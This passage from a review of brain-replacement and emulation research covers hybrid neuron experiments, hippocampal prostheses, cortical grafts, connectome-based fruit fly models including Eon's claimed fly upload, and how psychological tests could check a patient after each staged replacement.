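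### Copies, injuries and detours

In *Electronic neuron within a ganglion of a leech (Hirudo medicinalis)*, Aliaga, Busca and colleagues (2003) compared an electronic neuron directly with a living leech neuron. They chose the P cell, a pressure-sensing neuron that excites another neuron called AP. In each of ten experiments, they made the P cell fire with a train of five pulses and recorded AP's response, then did the same with the electronic neuron connected to AP. They adjusted the artificial synapse's strength and the rate at which its simulated neurotransmitter disappeared. With the right settings, AP fired the same number of spikes at the same times as it had with the P cell.

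That agreement alone isn't very impressive, because the experimenters tuned the device to produce it. More usefully, they also changed AP's voltage and found that AP's responses to the P cell and to the device shifted in a similar way. Moravec's patient makes the same comparison by pressing and releasing the button, but relies on what he feels, while the experimenters used a recording.

Aliaga and colleagues left the P cell in the ganglion and stopped stimulating it, although they write that their device "replaces" a neuron. The electronic neuron didn't respond to touch, since a stimulator controlled when it fired. They tested the output side of a replacement but not the input side.

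Neural circuits that work equally well can differ in ways that affect how they respond to damage. Sakurai and colleagues, in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, studied the connection between two neurons in the swimming circuit of a sea slug. Its strength varied from one slug to another, but all of them swam equally well. The researchers then made a lesion that removed about half of the connections between the two neurons. Some slugs could still swim almost normally and others were badly impaired, depending on the strength of the connections that remained. The researchers could change how much harm the lesion did by strengthening or weakening the connection with computer-generated synapses.

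A component with one slightly wrong synapse could likewise work well until surgeons replaced the piece next to it. In a staged transfer, they will eventually replace all the neighboring pieces.

Behaviour can also return without the lost part being replaced. In *Circumventing Neural Damage in a C. elegans Chemosensory Circuit*, Rabinowitch, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2021) removed a pair of neurons that the worm uses to move towards chemicals. They then altered the worms' genes so that two neighbouring pairs of neurons formed electrical connections with each other. The worms could follow chemicals again. The new connections bypassed the missing neurons, with no artificial cell involved. A tester who looked only at where the worms went might have concluded that something had taken over the missing neurons' work.

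### A thalamus with simulated neighbours

The thalamus, deep in the brain, passes signals from the senses to the cortex, but largely stops doing so during sleep. In *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits*, Le Masson and colleagues (2002) studied how this happens by connecting living relay neurons in slices of thalamus to two artificial partners. One imitated the spikes that arrive from the eye. The other imitated an inhibitory cell that the relay neuron excites and that inhibits the relay neuron in return.

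The researchers then varied the gain of this feedback loop, meaning how strongly the relay neuron was inhibited in response to its firing. The relay neuron's spikes followed the signals from the simulated eye until the gain passed a critical value. The circuit then tended to oscillate and its output no longer matched its input, which would cut the cortex off from the eye much as sleep does. Noradrenaline, a chemical that the brain releases when it is alert, made the output follow the input more closely.

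In this experiment, the artificial cells acted as partners for a living neuron. Nobody removed a working part and compared the results before and after, so the experiment counts as assistance, but it shows an important risk for replacement. If a patient received an artificial version of these inhibitory cells with its gain set slightly too high, a test of the component alone might miss the fault, because it appears only when the loop is closed. The patient could lose their sight even though the eye and the visual cortex were undamaged.

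The chemical result also suggests that if a drug or an ordinary change in alertness moves the critical value, the component has to work both before and after the change.

The living cells in such a circuit also need input that resembles what the rest of the brain would send. In *Cortically-Controlled Population Stochastic Facilitation as a Plausible Substrate for Guiding Sensory Transfer*, Béhuret, Deleuze and colleagues (2013) imitated the cortex's influence on a similar hybrid by injecting a random mixture of excitation and inhibition. They could control how much of this input different thalamic cells shared. Random input with realistic statistics is enough to study how the thalamus works, but it lacks the information in real cortical signals. A replacement for a person's cortex would have to reproduce that information as well as the statistics.

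### Timing, drift and calibration

A computer in a hybrid circuit must finish every step on time. Ordinary operating systems interrupt programs to do other work, and the user has little control over this. *RTHybrid* (Amaducci, Reyes-Sanchez and colleagues, 2019), from Pablo Varona's group in Madrid, measured the resulting delays. The group ran a loop 20,000 times a second, leaving 50 microseconds per round, while other programs kept the computer as busy as possible. The delays exceeded 50 microseconds only on ordinary Linux without a processor core reserved for the task. They stayed within the limit on all three versions of Linux modified for real-time work.

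Each system had two runs of five minutes, or 12 million rounds in total. By the rule of three, 12 million rounds without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to one in four million. At 20,000 rounds a second, that could mean a late step as often as every 200 seconds, or 432 a day. One late step would hardly affect a stomach rhythm with a cycle of about a second. It might matter in a fast circuit, or if many components shared a computer and were all late at once.

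The component's signals must also have the right amplitude and speed. Neurons of the same kind differ in the height and shape of their spikes, so Pinto and colleagues added an adjustable amplifier that reshaped the electronic neuron's voltage to suit each living neuron it was connected to. Such adjustments are difficult to make by trial and error. *Assisted construction of hybrid circuits* (Reyes-Sanchez, Elices Ocon and colleagues, 2018) describes software that automatically scales the model to the cell, tunes the synapse and corrects for drift in the recorded voltage.

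The recorded voltage can drift even if the cell hasn't changed. If it slowly rises by 10 millivolts, a model with a fixed threshold will start responding when it shouldn't. Reyes-Sanchez, Amaducci and colleagues (2023), in *Automatized offline and online exploration to achieve a target dynamics*, dealt with this by resetting the threshold in every cycle, as a percentage of the cell's current voltage range. That works for a neuron that keeps repeating the same rhythm, but it might hide a real change in other neurons.

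The same researchers wanted to know which settings would make a model delay its firing in proportion to the cycle length of a crab's living LP neuron. This is a stricter test than comparing average rates, because the model has to get the timing right in each cycle.

Testing 900 combinations of settings one at a time on a 148-second recording would take 37 hours in real time. Sharing the work among 180 processor cores reduced the search from one or two days to two or three hours. The work can be shared like this only when signals run one way, from the recording to the model. Once the model sends signals back, the living neuron's activity depends on what it receives. Every combination then needs its own live trial, and the tissue may die before the experimenters finish.

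For two-way circuits they therefore used a genetic algorithm, which tries a few settings, keeps and recombines the best, and repeats until one works well enough. Finding one working setting is enough in a laboratory, but it doesn't solve the problem of degeneracy in a patient.

For staged transfer, whether a test is one-way or two-way probably matters more than the computer's speed. Builders can run a one-way shadow test on thousands of candidate components at once, but they can run a two-way substitution test on only one candidate at a time in any given place.

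### Scaling up to groups of neurons

Experimenters can't place an electrode inside each neuron when they work with more than a few cells, so they use electrodes that sit between cells and affect many at once. In *Generation of Locomotor-Like Activity in the Isolated Rat Spinal Cord*, an artificial rhythm generator with two groups of four neurons drove a rat's spinal cord through such electrodes. The researchers tested 15 to 26 stimulation sites per cord, typically with pulses of 150 to 300 microamps. The current in a dynamic clamp is usually a few nanoamps, tens of thousands of times smaller. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how much control is lost, because most of the larger current flows around the cells and not into them.

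In *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, Jung, Brauer and Abbas connected a lamprey's spinal cord in both directions to a chip that imitates the cord's own rhythm generator. The cord and chip together produced stable oscillations. Both experiments are cases of assistance, because neither device replaced a rhythm generator that the researchers had removed. Vassanelli and Mahmud concluded in 2016 that nobody could yet read from and write to hundreds or thousands of neurons at micrometre resolution.

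### A chip that learns in place of the cerebellum

In *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis for the substitution of a cerebellar learning function in anesthetized rats*, Hogri, Bamford and colleagues (2015) tried to replace a form of learning that depends on the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. In this form of learning, a rat that repeatedly hears a sound just before a puff of air hits its eye learns to blink at the sound.

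The researchers built a chip with simplified versions of the cerebellum's rules for changing its synapses. Electrodes recorded from areas that normally send signals to the cerebellum, and the chip's output went to the pathway that normally carries the cerebellum's commands. As the researchers repeatedly paired the sound with the air puff, the chip learned to trigger a blink in response to the sound. Anaesthetised rats don't normally acquire this reflex, so the learning almost certainly took place in the chip.

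Anatomically, the chip was a bypass around the living cerebellum, which was still in the skull. But the chip took over one of the cerebellum's functions, which makes it closer to a replacement than the detour in the worm. That function is a tiny part of what a cerebellum does. The researchers never tested balance, posture or the timing of ordinary movements.

The chip started with no memories. Hogri and colleagues see it as an advantage that their approach needs no earlier recordings from the brain region, because the chip can learn from experience once it is connected. That would suit a patient who has lost the tissue, but a staged transfer also has to put what the old tissue had learned into the new component, which is the hard part. With this chip, a rat that had learned to blink at a bell before the operation would have to learn it again.

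### The hippocampal prosthesis

The longest series of experiments on a larger part of the brain involves the hippocampus, which we need to form new memories of events. Theodore Berger and Dong Song at the University of Southern California developed the models, and Robert Hampson and Sam Deadwyler at Wake Forest led much of the work in animals and patients.

Signals cross the hippocampus from the dentate gyrus to CA3 and then to CA1. In *VLSI Implementation of a Nonlinear Neuronal Model*, Hsiao, Chan and colleagues (2006) tested a replacement for CA3 in slices of rat brain. They cut the fibres that leave CA3, recorded the signals arriving from the dentate gyrus, passed them to a chip that modelled CA3's responses, and stimulated CA1 with the chip's output. The chip largely restored CA1's normal response to random trains of pulses, as measured in an intact slice.

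This is the clearest replacement of a group of neurons in the series. The original neurons could no longer influence their target, the replacement component received their inputs and supplied their outputs, and the researchers had a baseline for comparison. But a brain slice has no behaviour, and the researchers measured the summed response of many CA1 cells. Very different patterns of individual spikes could give the same sum.

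In *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory*, Berger, Hampson and colleagues (2011) trained rats to press one of two levers, wait, and then press the other. They recorded neurons in CA3 and CA1 and fitted a model that predicted CA1's spikes from CA3's. When they gave the rats a drug that weakened transmission in the hippocampus, the rats made more mistakes. Stimulating CA1 with patterns from the model improved their performance, and it also helped rats that had received no drug.

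The second result shows that the stimulation assisted the hippocampus, at least in the undrugged animals, because it improved a hippocampus that was already working normally. Even under the drug, most of the tissue was still alive, and CA1 still had to pass the pattern on to the rest of the brain.

The task also required very little of the model, because a rat needs only one bit of information per trial to remember which of two levers it pressed. A stimulus could supply that bit in many ways, some of them quite unlike an ordinary memory. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013) later took patterns from trained rats and delivered them to others that had no experience of the delay, and the recipients did better. If a pattern from another animal can help, success with a rat's own pattern is weaker evidence that the model has captured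 anything specific to that rat.

In *Facilitation of memory encoding in primate hippocampus by a neuroprosthesis that promotes task-specific neural firing*, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2013) gave monkeys a harder task, in which they saw an image and later picked it out from several. The researchers used the same kind of model to stimulate CA1 while the monkeys were looking at the first image. The monkeys did better on the more difficult trials. Nobody had silenced their hippocampus, so the stimulation again assisted it rather than replacing it.

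The first results from patients followed in 2018. The volunteers had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues report that stimulation based on each patient's own CA3 and CA1 activity improved short-term memory for images by 37% and performance on a later recognition test by 35%.

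In a follow-up with more mixed results, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested 14 patients with fixed stimulation patterns, each meant to strengthen memory for one category of image, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, 37.9% of combinations changed, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

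This is promising for medicine because the people who most need help seem to benefit most. But the 2024 method is further from replacement than the 2006 slice experiment, because a fixed pattern doesn't depend on what CA3 is doing at that moment and so can't perform CA3's function. No patient has had part of the hippocampus switched off while a model performed its function.

### Replacing cortex with new living tissue

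Jean Hébert, a neuroscientist who worked for many years at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, proposes gradually renewing the ageing neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, without electronics. Surgeons would remove small pieces and put young tissue in their place. If they leave enough time between operations, he argues, the new tissue could take on the functions of the old. He points to people with slow-growing tumours, who can keep abilities such as speech even as the tumour destroys the area that once supported them.

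Living tissue would avoid many of the problems of implants. It needs no power supply, and its cells can grow their own connections and release the right chemicals. But surgeons can't adjust its synapses, run a shadow test on it before putting it in, or switch back to the original afterwards.

Working in Hébert's laboratory, Quezada, Ward and colleagues tested the first step (*An In Vivo Platform for Rebuilding Functional Neocortical Tissue*, 2023). They sucked out a small piece of cortex from adult mice and filled the hole with cells from the developing brains of mouse embryos. Blood vessels had grown throughout the grafts within a week. The new neurons became electrically active within a month, sent fibres to appropriate parts of the brain and responded to visual stimuli.

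The original tissue was gone, so this was a physical replacement, but it is uncertain whether it was a functional one. A neuron that responds to light has received a signal from the eye, but the mouse may not use that neuron's output for anything. The experiment also included only one removal, so it did not test Hébert's central claim that functions can move if the replacement is slow enough.

A direct test would need an ability that the animal had learned before the operation. Researchers could train mice on a task that depends on a known area, replace half of that area, wait some months and then replace the other half. If the mice still performed the task without further training, the ability must have moved to other tissue. A second group would need the same removals without grafts, to check whether the remaining brain could compensate on its own. Silencing the grafts in the first group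 would show whether those mice depended on them.

Hébert moved to the US health research agency ARPA-H in 2024, and the agency has since set up a programme called FRONT to repair damaged neocortex with new tissue. FRONT aims to restore abilities after injuries such as strokes, which is easier than preserving what healthy tissue already holds. A stroke patient could regain speech by relearning it with grafted cortex, but a replacement for healthy tissue would have to keep existing memories, such as the names of a person's children, without relearning.

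### The experiments compared

| Part | Size | Was the original silenced? | Comparison | Duration | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model LP neuron, lobster | One neuron | No | Firing time of the model and the living LP | One laboratory session | Assisted |
| Electronic AB neuron, lobster | One neuron | Yes, removed from the circuit | Rhythm before removal, after it and with the component | One laboratory session | Replaced |
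| Electronic P cell, leech | One neuron | No, just not stimulated | Spikes in the same target cell | Brief trains of five pulses | Assisted, as a stand-in for the cell's output |
| Inhibitory partner, thalamus | One neuron and a simulated eye | No | Input and output spikes at different gains | One laboratory session | Assisted |
| Cerebellar chip, rat | One learned reflex | Anaesthesia prevented normal learning | Blinks to a sound before and after training | One session under anaesthesia | Bypassed, with one function replaced |
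| CA3 chip, rat brain slice | One region within a slice | Yes, by cutting its output | CA1's response in intact and repaired slices | One laboratory session | Replaced |
| Hippocampal model, rat | Signals from CA3 to CA1 at a few electrodes | Partly, by a drug, in some tests | Correct lever presses with and without stimulation | Repeated test sessions | Assisted |
| Hippocampal model, monkey | The same | No | Correct choices of image | Repeated test sessions | Assisted |
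| Hippocampal model, patients | The same | No | Memory for images with and without stimulation | Test sessions during a hospital stay | Assisted |
| Embryonic cortex, mouse | A small piece of cortex | Yes, removed | Growth, activity and responses to visual stimuli | At least a month | Replaced physically, function uncertain |

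## What emulations of small animal brains have shown

Researchers also work in stages by checking models of small nervous systems before attempting larger ones, and the fruit fly has become the main test case for this approach. In March 2026 a company announced that it had uploaded a fly.

### The detail-first strategy

Zanichelli and colleagues' "detail-first" plan is to learn from worms, larval zebrafish and flies which details an emulation needs, while engineers make brain mapping cheaper and build computers with enough memory for a mammal's brain. The plan starts with small animals because nobody can measure nearly everything in a larger one. Even in small animals, no one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons individually at the same time. The highest share so far is about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in worms.

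Zanichelli and colleagues call a model that meets their minimum requirements a "minimal brain emulation". They rate models on seven scales: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail within each neuron, neuromodulation and time resolution. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons.

The field still has no standard test of an emulation's accuracy. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to check how a model behaves in a body and responds to perturbations, as well as how well it predicts neural activity. They scored existing models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them.

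### A fly brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map of one female fly's brain into a running model of 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Input pushes the neuron's voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting value:

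dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T.

Here v is the voltage, V is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input, which fades within a few milliseconds. If v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. An incoming spike changes g by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells. The change is positive or negative depending on the neurotransmitter, which software predicts from the microscope images.

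Shiu and colleagues chose only the 0.275 themselves and took the other numbers from earlier work. Solving the equation shows that a sudden jump in g raises v by at most about 16% of the jump, so roughly 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

The team tested the model mainly on feeding. Making the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second activated MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. After the team shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 became active in only 1 of 100 runs.

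In the largest test of the model on live flies, researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

Of the 164 predictions the team could check against experiments, 91% held. This slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the 106 types tested in the light experiment don't move the proboscis. A model that always predicted "no movement" would have been right for 87% of those types, compared with 95% for the real model. Without the light experiment, 84% of the remaining predictions held.

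The best evidence comes from surprising predictions. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons do, and experiments in live flies confirmed both predictions.

Some of the model's failures probably result from what it leaves out. A neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. Another type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include.

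### Eon's embodied fly

Shiu now works at Eon Systems, a startup that wants to emulate human brains. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had used the model to control a virtual body. He called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The 91% appears to come from the 164 predictions Shiu and colleagues made using a model without a body. It does not measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

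Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) came out two days later and is much more careful. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues to slices of banana, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts the body's sensory input into sensory neuron activity, updates the brain model, reads a few of its output neurons, and moves the body.

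The movements come from NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body. Other software engineers had trained its controllers to imitate real flies, and the brain model turns these controllers on and steers them. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon used only a few of them, and its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects speed or turning. They also connected a separate model of the visual system, but described its signals as "somewhat 'decorative'" because they barely affected behaviour.

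### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body like this hides faults in the brain model. Since the controllers already handle walking and balance, even random signals could produce fly-like movement. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. The glowing brain beside the fly in Eon's video showed activity in the visual model, which hardly influenced what the fly did.

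*The digital sphinx* (2026) shows that nobody can judge a brain model by how well its body walks. John Tuthill and colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs. Eon set its connections by hand and did not train a translator, so this experiment doesn't show that Eon's brain model contributed nothing.

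The Foundation wants evidence that the model's internal activity matches a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task. It also asks whether the model carries one individual's memories, and argues that a model without them is a generic fly model rather than an upload.

Eon had already conceded much of this in its technical account, where it calls the fly a research and demonstration platform and warns against treating it as proof that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour. Defenders of the project add that simple neurons on a real wiring diagram might have produced nothing like fly behaviour, so the fly-like behaviour they did produce is weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on the 2024 results, and the virtual body adds little to it.

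The critics seem right about the word "uploaded". Under the 2008 success levels, an individual emulation must match one particular brain more closely than it matches any other, and nobody has compared Eon's model with the fly it came from. One commentator suggested a much better test: teach a living fly something difficult, scan its brain, and check whether the model reproduces what the fly learned.

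### Models that include the nerve cord

The map behind Eon's fly covered only the brain. Two newer maps also include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can follow signals to the motor neurons. BANC comes from a female fly and MaleCNS from a male. Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented MaleCNS in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*.

The male map led many people to build virtual flies that played video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it was overtrained on a single track. In other projects, a trained program on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior.

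Careful studies test whether a result depends on the wiring by shuffling the connections and checking whether the result disappears. Guan, Zhao and colleagues did this with the leg circuits of two male flies in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026). Many shuffled networks produced a rhythm, and some produced a stronger one than the real wiring did, so a rhythm alone is not evidence that a model's wiring is correct.

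Comparing opposing muscles was a better test. Guan and colleagues scored how reliably signals to the muscles that extend a joint alternated with signals to the muscles that bend it. A score of 1 would mean perfect alternation, and a negative score means that both fire together. The MaleCNS network scored 0.31, and no shuffled version scored above 0.15. When the researchers swapped inputs between the motor neurons of opposing muscles, keeping the amount of input to each neuron nearly the same, the score fell to −0.08 but the rhythm remained.

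Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used the female map and kept every parameter from Shiu's model. They tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and wrote down the pass mark for each before testing it. Seven passed. The failures included the escape pathway, in which a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers a jump. In real flies, the giant fibre connects to the jump muscle's motor neuron partly through an electrical junction, which the map doesn't show. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand.

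*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026), the broadest study so far, ran both maps in virtual bodies. In both flies, sugar on the mouthparts extended the proboscis, the legs resisted a push, and command neurons could adjust the power and direction of flight. But neither fly could stand up. Muñoz Arias had to add an existing controller to make them walk and a trained one to make them fly.

The choice of neuron model also mattered. With spiking neurons, the leg circuits produced a rhythm in at most 5% of 4,320 runs, but the same wiring oscillated when the model used smoothly varying firing rates and a steady command. This result is a clear exception to Andregg's view, based on Eon's fly, that the wiring matters more than the neuron model.

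The table separates what each part contributed.

| Model | From the wiring | From a body model or trained controller | Set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues, 2024 | Which neurons respond to taste and touch, and which drive feeding and grooming | Nothing, it had no body | The strength of a synapse, and how fast sensory neurons fire |
| Eon Systems, March 2026 | When to feed, groom or turn | Walking and grooming movements | How senses drive neurons, and how neurons affect speed and turning |
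| Guan and colleagues, September 2026 | Alternation of opposing muscles | Nothing, it had no body | The scoring rule used to choose three overall settings for every network, real or shuffled |
| Minnick and colleagues, October 2026 | Seven known pathways, and whether to approach a smell | The leg movements of walking | The rule that turns the fly towards or away from a smell |
| Muñoz Arias, November 2026 | Feeding, a leg reflex, and commands for turning and flight | Coordinated walking and stable flight | Synapse strengths, sensor settings and some corrections to the map |

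### What happens when the model has to learn

The models built by Shiu and colleagues and by Eon have fixed connections. Andregg acknowledged that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories. Eon's fly is at the bottom of the scale for plasticity by the standard of a minimal brain emulation.

Minnick and colleagues added one kind of learning. Flies store memories of smells in the mushroom body, where neurons called Kenyon cells respond to each smell. When something bad happens while a fly is smelling something, dopamine weakens the output connections of the active Kenyon cells, and the fly comes to avoid that smell. Minnick and colleagues let these connections weaken in their model. Before training, all 20 simulated flies walked to the source of a smell, and afterwards none did.

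But simulated flies that received the punishment signal without the smell learned to avoid the smell too. In a living fly, 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells respond to a smell. In the model, 68% did, mostly the same ones for different smells, and they kept firing when there was no smell. Reducing the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value largely solved the problem, and the simulated flies then learned only when the smell and the punishment came together.

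The uncorrected model had already reached 95% of the smell sources in a set of obstacle courses with a mushroom body that could barely distinguish smells. Only the learning experiment showed how much this fault mattered. Builders who test a component before it can learn could miss a similar fault.

### Why the worm's connectome was not enough

Researchers have complete connectomes of about ten individual *C. elegans* worms. Models that combine the worm's nervous system with a simulated body and surroundings reproduce basic behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Yet the wiring poorly predicts how neural activity spreads through the living worm.

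Shiu and colleagues attribute this partly to chemical signals that travel outside the synapses. Modellers also have to guess the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. These guesses work surprisingly well for some circuits in the fly brain.

The fly model's success doesn't mean the fly is easier to emulate. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming because the inputs and outputs were well known, and they mostly asked whether a given neuron would fire. Predicting activity throughout the worm's nervous system is a much harder test. The fly model would probably do badly on an equivalent test, since it has no activity at rest, unlike a living fly's brain.

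### Swapping parts inside the software

Once a model of a whole nervous system is running, researchers can try something like Moravec's operation on it. They replace the detailed model of one region with a simpler one, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the animal's behaviour or the activity of neighbouring regions changes. If neither does, the missing detail was probably unnecessary for the task tested.

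Minnick and colleagues replaced an entire region of a simulated fly brain, the mushroom body, with a constant. In their model, the mushroom body's output affects smell-guided turning through a single number, which they call the valence. The fly approaches a smell when the valence is positive and turns away when it is negative. After they deleted the mushroom body, the fly never reached any of three smell sources in 20 runs. They then fixed the valence at 1.44, close to its usual value of 1.41, and the fly reached all three in every run.

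A constant replaced thousands of neurons and passed the behavioural test. But a constant can't change with training, which normally lowers the valence to −0.33. The swap also failed to restore the activity of the steering neuron DNa02, which fired less than half as often as before. Checking only where the fly went would have missed both problems.

Muñoz Arias rebuilt the navigation experiment and found why such a crude part was enough. A hand-written rule steers the fly by comparing the smell on its two sides, while the network supplies only the valence. The rebuilt version gave these results, out of 32 smell sources:

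| Version of the female fly | Sources reached |
|---|---|
| Intact network | 22.8 |
| Intact network, smell rule switched off | 1.9 |
| Intact network, valence fixed at 1 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled network, valence fixed at 1 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed, valence fixed at 1 | 24.8 |

The rebuilt fly did somewhat worse than the original, which had reached about 30 sources, but the comparison is still convincing. Shuffling the wiring had ruined navigation by changing one number, since the fly had no navigation circuit that the shuffle could damage. Minnick and colleagues note that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn. A substitution test can detect a fault in a region only if the fault changes the signals the region sends out, and here almost everything the mushroom body did had to pass through the valence.

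Muñoz Arias also swapped parts of the body, replacing the devices that move the legs with different kinds of motor and artificial muscle. The legs still resisted a push in all 20 combinations in the male fly and in 19 of 20 in the female. The combination that failed had motors on one joint of each leg and muscles on the others, but the reflex worked with motors on every joint. The failed combination missed the cut-off only narrowly, so the failure may not mean much, but it illustrates a risk peculiar to gradual replacement, which is that a half-replaced system can fail even when the original and the complete replacement both work.

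Software is a good place to look for such failures. Minnick and colleagues divide the fly's nervous system into 24 regions. Researchers could replace each region alone in 24 tests and every pair in another 276. Testing every combination of original and replaced regions would take about 16.8 million runs, but researchers could test a sample and look for an order of replacement that avoids combinations that fail.

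### Gwern's modular brain

These swaps require a working model of the whole animal, which nobody has for a mammal. In *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposes a way to start without one. An AUNN, a type of neural network Gwern devised, learns to reproduce any item in a dataset from its index. Each brain region would have its own module, trained on whatever recordings and scans of that region exist, even if they come from different animals. The modules would exchange compact summaries of their activity.

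Gwern would also train all the modules together to match measurements of the whole brain, such as EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. This would help fill in unmapped connections between regions. When scientists had a realistic simulation of one region, they would swap it in for that region's module and let the remaining modules stand in for the rest of the brain. Eventually they might replace most of the brain model this way, using the weakest modules to choose which regions to scan next.

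This order of work is attractive because researchers would have a complete but crude model from the beginning and could test each improvement inside it. But Gwern admits to "furiously handwaving" about how to train the modules on whole-brain measurements. Degeneracy is also a serious problem, since a huge number of different brains could produce the same EEG.

Replacing a region with a more accurate version might even make the whole model worse, because modules trained together can learn to compensate for one another's errors. If one module always responds too weakly, its neighbours may learn to amplify its signals, and they would then amplify an accurate replacement's signals too much. Researchers would have to retrain the neighbours after each swap, which would make it hard to tell whether the new part had improved the model or the other modules had adjusted to it. To find out, they could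 keep some recordings of the neighbouring regions out of all the training and check whether each swap helped the model predict them.

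## Checking the whole person after each replacement

A patient could seem unchanged after receiving a bad component, because the living tissue around it can adjust to the fault, as the modules in Gwern's proposal might. Doctors would therefore have to compare the patient with measurements from before the first operation, then work out how much the component contributed to the patient's performance. Nobody has yet received such a component, but research on psychological tests, brain tumours and silenced brain areas suggests how these checks would have to work.

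### What the tests would cover

Linssen and Koene suggest comparing a complete emulation with the original person on a large set of standard psychological tests. Doctors could use the same tests on someone with a partly replaced brain. They could test memory by asking the patient to redraw an abstract figure, or to watch a series of letters and respond whenever one matches the letter three places earlier. Moving pegs on a board, typing or playing an instrument would test movement, and retelling a story would test language. The patient would also take aptitude tests in their areas of expertise and answer questions about their past.

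The questions about the past matter because a reconstruction that misses synapses could erase or distort old memories without affecting general ability. They are also hard to reuse, since each answer refreshes the memory and may store a new copy elsewhere in the brain. If the patient records 1,000 memories that relatives can confirm, testers can ask ten new questions after each of 100 replacements. If a component has erased 5% of the patient's old memories, ten questions have only a 40% chance of involving at least one erased memory.

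Linssen and Koene want testers to check every test for reliability and validity. A reliable test gives the same person about the same score whenever they take it, whoever gives it and whichever version they use. Testers can check this by splitting the test in half and comparing the two scores. Detecting a loss takes longer with an unreliable test. If a patient's score on a word list normally varies by two points from session to session, testers need about eight sessions to detect a loss of two points, or about 31 if it varies by four.

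A valid test measures what it is meant to measure and predicts how people manage in real life. Linssen and Koene warn that norms can mislead when psychologists test people from a different culture, and a partly artificial brain might cause a similar problem. A patient whose new component stored information perfectly could get an excellent score on a memory test without remembering anything the way they used to.

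The aim is to match the patient's profile of strengths and weaknesses. Linssen and Koene give the example of a person with dyslexia, whose emulation should be dyslexic too. Suppose someone scores 85 for reading and 115 for memory before a replacement, and 100 for both afterwards. The component has failed both comparisons, even though the average is unchanged and the reading score has improved. The patient may well want to read better, but they should be able to choose that separately.

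Linssen and Koene warn that even a full battery of tests is necessary but not sufficient, and this applies to these tests too. Some of them probably overlap, other tests may be missing, and some biological processes have effects on behaviour that are very hard to detect unless they are tested for specifically. Carboncopies also requires that the patient keep a subjective sense of self, which no ability test can settle.

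### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

After each operation, doctors could compare the patient with the original baseline or with the results from the previous step. If they compare only with the previous step, small losses could pass each check and add up to a large one, though this comparison seems the natural choice because only one component has changed since then.

Take a patient who normally remembers 12 words from a list of 20, with a session-to-session standard deviation of 1.5 words. Each replacement lowers the score by 0.05 of that deviation, or less than a tenth of a word. After 100 replacements the total loss is 5 deviations, and the patient remembers four or five words. If each replacement were equally likely to raise or lower the score, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical total would be

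0.05 × √100 = 0.5 deviations,

or less than one word. Errors in the same direction are a real possibility, though, if every component shares the same flawed theory.

The number of sessions needed to detect a shift of d deviations from a known baseline is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 7.85 / d².

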